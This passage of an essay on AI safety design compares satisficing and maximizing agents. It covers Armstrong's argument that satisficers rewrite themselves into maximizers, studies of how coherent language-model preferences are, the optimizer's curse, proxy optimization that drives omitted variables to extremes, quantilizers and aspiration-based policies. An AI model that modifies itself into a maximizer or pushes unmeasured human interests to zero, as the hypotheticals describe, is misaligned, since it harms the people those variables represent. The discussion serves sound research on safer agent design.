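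Another commenter, BruceyB, gave a case where it doesn't. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine clips, and if she refuses them, he offers her ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Before the toss, she can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 clips, which is below the target. She can expect to meet it only by turning herself into a maximizer, because she would then refuse the nine and take the ten, for an expected ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 clips.

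Sally has a reason to change only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than nine. With a target above nine, she would refuse the nine clips anyway, so she would already behave like a maximizer on this show. Even when she has a reason to change, a promise to refuse one prize would work just as well, if she could bind herself to it, and would not alter the rest of her character.

One commenter pointed out that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she followed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole strategy in advance and sticks to it. She would choose the strategy "refuse nine, take ten". Armstrong took this as support for his argument, since such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. Another commenter answered that this satisficer would still be closer to the original one, because when several strategies reach the threshold, it can choose among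 them by whatever rule it used before.

Another objection was that a satisficer should be defined as a maximizer whose utility is capped. Sally would then value the ten clips at nine, expect 8.5 whatever she did, and have no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong agreed, but thought the remaining disagreement was about words. Satisficers tend to become maximizers under his definition and are maximizers from the start under the capped one.

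He later looked for agents that would resist the change. *Defining a limited satisficer* lists properties such an agent should have. For example, it shouldn't give effective help to a maximizer with the same utility function, which would rule out becoming one. It also shouldn't have large effects on the world to achieve small gains. These requirements don't specify how to build the agent.

Armstrong's 2017 post *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes a more definite design, an agent whose score rises with expected utility up to a point and then falls. A commenter under the 2011 post had suggested a simple version, which scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximizer would push the expected number far above 11, so this agent has a reason not to become one.

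However, the rule applies only to the average number of clips. A plan with a 1-in-1,000 chance of releasing a maximizer that makes 9,000 clips, and no clips otherwise, has an expected value of nine and scores 1. The agent would avoid a plan that was certain to turn it into a maximizer, but might accept one with a small chance of doing so.

For an agent that serves many people, Armstrong's argument is strongest when the designer sets a high threshold, because the agent is then less likely to reach it by satisficing. Lowering the threshold weakens the argument, but the designer must then accept worse results for those people.

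### Do larger language models have more coherent preferences?

A maximizer needs an objective that ranks its options consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models come closer to having one as they grow. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options reversed, then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for random variation.

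Larger models' preferences were easier to fit in this way. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of the possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The score doesn't show whether their other answers were good enough by some threshold or simply inconsistent.

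The models in Mazeika and colleagues' study had to answer "A" or "B", so a model that couldn't compare two outcomes still had to pick one. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that high-level findings from that study don't replicate when a model can say that it is indifferent. In their own tests of five models, changes such as reversing the order of a survey's answer options often shifted the responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

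*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) partly replicates this finding. The researchers made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose, so that the choice had a consequence. When the tasks were Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. For professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, and not statistically significant, once the researchers removed models that strongly favoured whichever option came in a certain position. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider a model whose choices form cycles incoherent, whatever the cause.

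A different test gave less favourable results. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements from the 2025 study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The table gives the rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

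| GPT-5.4 version | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the middle-sized model did best in both columns. So, at least in this family, reasoning improved consistency more than increasing model size did. But the pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning on.

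The test is strict, because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. The test also assumes a complete ordering. An agent that can't compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album might choose the egg today and the album tomorrow, even if somebody adds a dollar to the egg in between. It would fail the test without ever preferring a worse egg to a better one.

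Inconsistent choices may also come from several consistent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found more cycles in the choices of seven openly available models than any single ranking with independent random noise could explain. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better. They compare this to Condorcet's voting cycles, which can arise even when each voter's ranking is consistent. They don't claim that the rankings exist as separate parts inside the model.

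If the comparison holds, training one model on the writing of millions of people doesn't necessarily merge their preferences into one objective. But conflicting values can't be the only reason a model's answers require several rankings. It took nearly five rankings to account for how one small model, OLMo 3 7B, answered questions about which of two American cities has more people. The model probably hadn't learned the cities' populations, and the method is also less reliable with that many rankings.

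Models can also avoid cycles and still choose inconsistently. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. But the models violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, so their relative preference between two options could depend on what else was available, as it did for the people choosing cameras.

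A consistent ranking doesn't show that a model will work to get what it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models predicted 94.4% of their choices between new pairs of outcomes. But Wang and colleagues note in discussing the study that using those preferences as incentives did not reliably affect the models' performance.

All these experiments measure the models' own preferences, whereas Hagen expected an AI to work out and combine other people's. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied a step in that process in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They asked six language models for numerical judgments about a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for an item, using examples with flights, apartments and hotels. The answers had large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function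 could reproduce. An agent could fit a utility function to such answers, maximize it perfectly, and still misrepresent the judgments it started from.

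## Settling for good enough when the combined objective may be wrong

SteveG remarked that a perfect utility function would be "mistaken from the moment it is created", and this is probably true of any objective that combines billions of people's preferences. The highest-ranked option may then rank highest because of a mistake. Whether the agent should settle for a lower-ranked option depends on whether it has misjudged how well some options do by its objective or the objective leaves out something people want.

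### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent estimates the values of ten options that are all truly worth 0, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks an option at random, it gets what it expects on average, but if it picks the option with the highest estimate, it expects about 1.54 on average and gets 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

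The highest estimate usually has a large error in its favour, and a longer list gives more chances for a large error. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate falls below v, and the estimates are independent, the chance that all n fall below v is F(v)ⁿ. For standard normal estimates, the highest averages 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten and 3.24 with 1,000. So an agent that examines more options should expect more disappointment, unless its estimates also improve.

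*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that covers any unbiased estimates. Call the option with the highest estimate H and the truly best option T. H's estimate is at least as high as T's, and H's true value is no higher than T's. H's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as T's does. Because the estimates are unbiased, T's excess is zero on average, so H's is zero or more on average.

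The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ in true value. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler originally reported an overestimate of 0.22, but in 2007 they corrected that figure, which came from an error in their simulation.

A satisficer is also subject to the optimizer's curse. If every option is worth 0 and a satisficer takes the first one with an estimate above 1, the estimate it accepts averages about 1.53, so it is about as disappointed as a maximizer with ten options. Its disappointment doesn't grow with the number of options, which helps anyone who has to plan around the estimate. But when all the estimates are equally accurate and the agent has no other reason to favour one option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

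Serving many people can make an agent's estimate of their average utility more accurate. If the agent misjudges each person's utility independently, with a standard deviation of 10, its error about the average utility of 10,000 people has a standard deviation of only 0.1. But a mistake that shifts every estimate in the same direction, such as a misunderstanding of what people mean by health, doesn't shrink as the population grows.

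### Equal-weight portfolios

Investors face the same problem when they estimate returns, and a crude rule often works as well as optimization. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 ways of optimizing a portfolio with putting an equal amount into each asset. Across seven datasets, none of the 14 consistently did better on returns that weren't used to fit the models. They calculated that, for a portfolio of 25 assets, an investor would need about 3,000 months of data before optimization based on past returns beat equal weights.

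Suppose two funds each have an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns are independent. With a risk aversion of λ = 2, an even split scores 5% and putting everything into one fund scores 3%. An investor with ten years of data will typically misjudge the difference between the two expected returns by about nine percentage points. If she takes her estimates at face value, an apparent difference of eight points is enough to make her put everything into one fund, and she will do this more than a third of the time.

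This supports TRIZ-Ingenieur, who cited Gigerenzer's simple rules for investing, more than it supports SteveG. An investor who splits her money equally has no threshold and isn't turning down a portfolio she thinks is better. A maximizer would also choose an even split if she had no good reason to expect more from one fund than the other and they were equally risky.

### When the objective leaves something out

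More data wouldn't help if the objective omitted something that matters. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those variables.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. If the agent settles on an optimum, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

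Suppose three people share 100 units and the agent's objective leaves out the third. If the agent weights the other two equally and each extra unit is worth less to them than the last, it gives them 50 each. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, total utility across all three is 14.1, compared with 17.3 for an equal split. If utility is the logarithm of the share, the total falls without limit as the third person's share approaches zero.

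Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the damage has no upper limit under two conditions. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. More exactly, for any level of true utility, the states that the resource limit allows and that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Logarithmic utility meets both conditions. With square-root utility, the third person's utility can't fall below 0, which limits the loss.

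They also describe a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Say the first two start at 4 and the others at 5, for a total of 18. If the objective mentions only revenue and engagement, the system can raise both to 5, which brings the total to 20, the highest possible. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being until both reach 0. Revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and the total falls to about 14.1.

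In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the first condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose people care about the sum of happiness and beauty, but an agent maximizes only happiness and ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. That outcome is worse than the starting point if they began with 3 of each, but better if they began with 2 of each. The condition is too weak because it holds in both cases. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though leaving something out of the objective can do harm under those as well.

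Neth's own condition is that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every possible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the present state. Neth compares omitted features to parties with no representative in a negotiation. The condition seems plausible when the omitted features are the interests of whole groups of people. It doesn't require a complete ranking, so SteveG could accept it without agreeing to merge orthogonal measures.

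This may not happen often in practice. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that an agent will probably push omitted variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is less obvious when the agent only has to bring its variables to plausible values. For example, an agent that divides 100 units among three people and must give the first two at least 30 each has 40 left over. If it picks at random among the divisions that meet both thresholds, the third person gets 13.3 units on average. But the thresholds also allow 50, 50 and 0, so an agent that searches for an acceptable division and examines this one first will take it.

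Stopping early could do more good than a fixed threshold. In the recommendation example, the best time to stop is when the total reaches 20. Neth suggests letting an agent optimize an imperfect objective until people notice that things are getting worse, then stopping it and looking for a better objective. This is hard to notice because the harm may appear late or have another cause, and designers often omit a variable because they can't measure it.

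### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed a different safeguard in *Quantilizers* (2016), the quantilizer, which doesn't require anyone to know what the objective leaves out.

1. The designer supplies a distribution of plans that they trust, such as the plans experienced officials would propose.
2. The agent ranks these plans by its objective.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the distribution's probability.
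4. It draws one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

With q = 0.1, the agent draws from the top tenth of plans. A plan that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being drawn from the whole distribution now has a 1-in-100 chance if it is in the top tenth, and no chance otherwise. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm, however we measure it, is at most 1/q times that of drawing from the whole trusted distribution. If one official plan in 10,000 would cause a disaster, the quantilizer has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one on each draw. A maximizer might cause one every time, if the disastrous plan scored highest.

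The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution, and it weakens over a series of decisions. If the agent quantilizes three successive decisions separately, a disaster that requires a particular choice in each one can become up to 1,000 times as likely.

A quantilizer is a satisficer in the sense relevant to SteveG and Hagen, because it accepts plans that it ranks below others it could have chosen. It may even choose a dominated plan.

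### Aspiration-based policies

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that never merges its measures into one number. Its user instead specifies a set of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent must make its expected result fall within this set. It needs an accurate model of its world, which must have finitely many states and never return to one it has left.

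1. It finds reference policies whose expected results surround an acceptable result. With two measures it needs three policies, whose results form a triangle.
2. It picks one candidate action by any method it likes, and one more in the direction of each reference policy.
3. It sets a target for what should follow each candidate, by shifting the acceptable set to where that action can lead and shrinking it if necessary.
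4. It finds probabilities for the candidates that keep the average of these targets within the acceptable set, making the freely chosen candidate as likely as possible. It then draws one and carries it out.
5. It observes the result, adjusts its target to the new situation and returns to step 2.

Suppose an agent has one decision left. It can give two people utilities of (9, 1), (1, 9), (6, 6) or (0, 0), and the user wants each person's expected utility to be between 3.5 and 4.5. If the agent freely chooses (6, 6) as its candidate, it can take that option with probability ¾ and (0, 0) otherwise, which gives each person an expected utility of 4.5. The agent then meets its target by sometimes withholding a benefit from both people.

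This would be a poor way to treat people, but Dima and colleagues don't assume that more of every measure is better. An upper limit makes sense for room temperature or the amount of a drug. It also gives the agent a reason not to turn itself into a maximizer, as with the agent that wanted between 8 and 11 paperclips. With only one measure, a user who wants no upper limit can set it at the highest achievable value. The agent then starts as a satisficer, although its later, narrower targets may exclude the maximum.

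The main attraction of a target is that many policies can usually meet it, so the agent can choose among them based on safety. It could prefer actions with few side effects, or choose at random, since Dima and colleagues think a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". In their experiments, they tested how quickly the algorithm finds reference policies, but not whether the agent does less harm.

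An agent can also meet a target on average by causing terrible outcomes. SatisfIA, the research project behind the design, gives the example of an agent that must restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's algorithms use less extreme actions and can favour results that vary little, but meeting a target on average doesn't require either.

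### A maximizer that allows for its own mistakes

Hagen could reply that a good maximizer already takes uncertainty into account. Smith and Winkler recommend that it combine each estimate with its prior expectation. Suppose the true values of a ministry's plans are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation τ of 10, and the errors in estimating them are also normally distributed. Plan X has an estimate of 80, with an error whose standard deviation σ is 20. Plan Y has an estimate of 65, with a σ of only 5. The weight on each estimate is τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is 0.2 for X and 0.8 for Y. The corrected values are 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 56 for X and 50 + 0.8 × 15 = 62 for Y, so the maximizer chooses Y.

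A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave a similar example with ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine have unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60, and each holds only 45 coins. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

Uncertainty about how much weight each person should get can also lead to a compromise. Suppose two people's scores for three options are A (9, 1), B (6, 6) and C (1, 9), and an agent choosing among them thinks the correct weights are equally likely to be 3:1 or 1:3. If the weights add up to 1, A scores 7 or 3 and C scores 3 or 7, so both average 5. B scores 6 either way, so the agent chooses B, although it isn't the best option under either set of weights.

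But the agent acts exactly like one that is certain of the average weights, so it isn't cautious in any further sense. If the only compromise is D (4, 4), it will choose A or C. It still has a reason to ask people first, because knowing the right weights would let it score 7 instead of 5.

The same reasoning can protect someone the objective nearly left out. In the division of 100 units, suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the third person should count as much as the others, and otherwise should not count at all. With logarithmic utility, the agent divides the units in proportion to the expected weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, so the third person gets about 4.8 units. With linear utility, that person gets nothing. If the agent has never considered that a third person might count, that person gets nothing whatever the shape of the utility function.

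Ben-Haim objects to the correction by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions it requires. An agent can estimate some of them from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a similar paper a year later. But the agent can still get the model wrong.

The table compares four agents that choose among 1,000 plans whose true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the first column of results, every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, ten plans have errors with a standard deviation of 10, and no agent knows which ten.

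| Agent | True value of its choice, on average: all estimates equally accurate | Ten estimates much less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer that assumes every error has a standard deviation of 1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Maximizer that suspects one estimate in 100 is much less accurate | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of estimates | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Searcher that takes the first estimate above 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

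The trusting maximizer does best when its assumption is right. When the assumption is wrong, it almost always picks one of the ten badly measured plans, which tend to have the most extreme estimates, and does hardly better than choosing at random. The quantilizer and the searcher score about the same in either case. The suspicious maximizer beats both in both columns. It doesn't know which estimates are bad, but accurate estimates almost never exceed 6 here, so it treats an estimate of 15 as suspect.

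So Hagen's reply works if the agent has allowed for the right kind of mistake. The case for satisficing depends on mistakes that nobody allowed for, and it is stronger when these do serious damage. If the badly measured plans are worth about 0, the quantilizer beats the trusting maximizer overall only if the chance that such plans are on the list is at least about one in two. If each of them also did hidden harm of 20, a one-in-twenty chance would be enough.

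Greater intelligence may not remove this kind of mistake. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* hoped that a superintelligence would have less trouble judging its own uncertainty. Another expected the problem to be just as serious, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it, including the superintelligence's model of itself.

Ben-Haim offers a method that doesn't need probabilities. The designer chooses the lowest acceptable value, and the agent picks the plan that could tolerate the largest error before falling below it. We measure a plan's tolerance by subtracting the required value from its estimate and dividing by the typical size of its error. If the ministry requires 50, X has a tolerance of (80 − 50)/20 = 1.5 and Y has (65 − 50)/5 = 3, so Y wins. If it requires 70, X has a tolerance of 0.5 and Y's estimate is already too low, so X wins.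 The agent still needs to know how large the errors typically are, and its choice depends on the threshold the designer chose.

### Who sets the thresholds?

Thresholds, like weights, affect whom the result favours, so we can sometimes work out what weights a threshold implies. Suppose an agent can choose A, which gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, B, which gives them 6 each, or any lottery between A and B. It must guarantee the first person a certain expected utility before doing as well as it can for the second. With a threshold of 6, it chooses B. With a threshold of 7.5, it tosses a fair coin between A and B, which gives the second person an expected utility of only 3.5. Compared with B, the first person gains 1.5 and the second loses 2.5. Anyone who defends the higher threshold using a weighted sum of the two people's utilities must therefore give the first person at least five-thirds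 of the second person's weight.

Dima and colleagues acknowledge that their design builds trade-offs into the acceptable set. In the shopping example, the user asks for ten pieces of fruit in any mix, which makes an apple and an orange interchangeable. If the set specified 100 hospital places in any mix of two towns, a place in one town would count as a full substitute for a place in the other, which residents might dispute.

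People who know that an agent will meet their minimum needs also have a reason to exaggerate them. If three people share 100 units and the first convinces the agent that they need 50 instead of 30, the agent can guarantee the other two only 50 between them instead of 70. Somebody has to decide which claims to believe and what to do if they add up to more than 100.

A quantilizer has no threshold for each person, but whoever supplies its trusted distribution has a similar power. Suppose the designer uses plans that officials have made in the past, and 99% of these gave nothing to a particular minority. Plans that give the minority something have a probability of 0.01 in this distribution, so with q = 0.1 the quantilizer chooses one at most 10% of the time, even if its objective ranks them above all the others. The limit that keeps rare disasters unlikely applies to rare improvements too.
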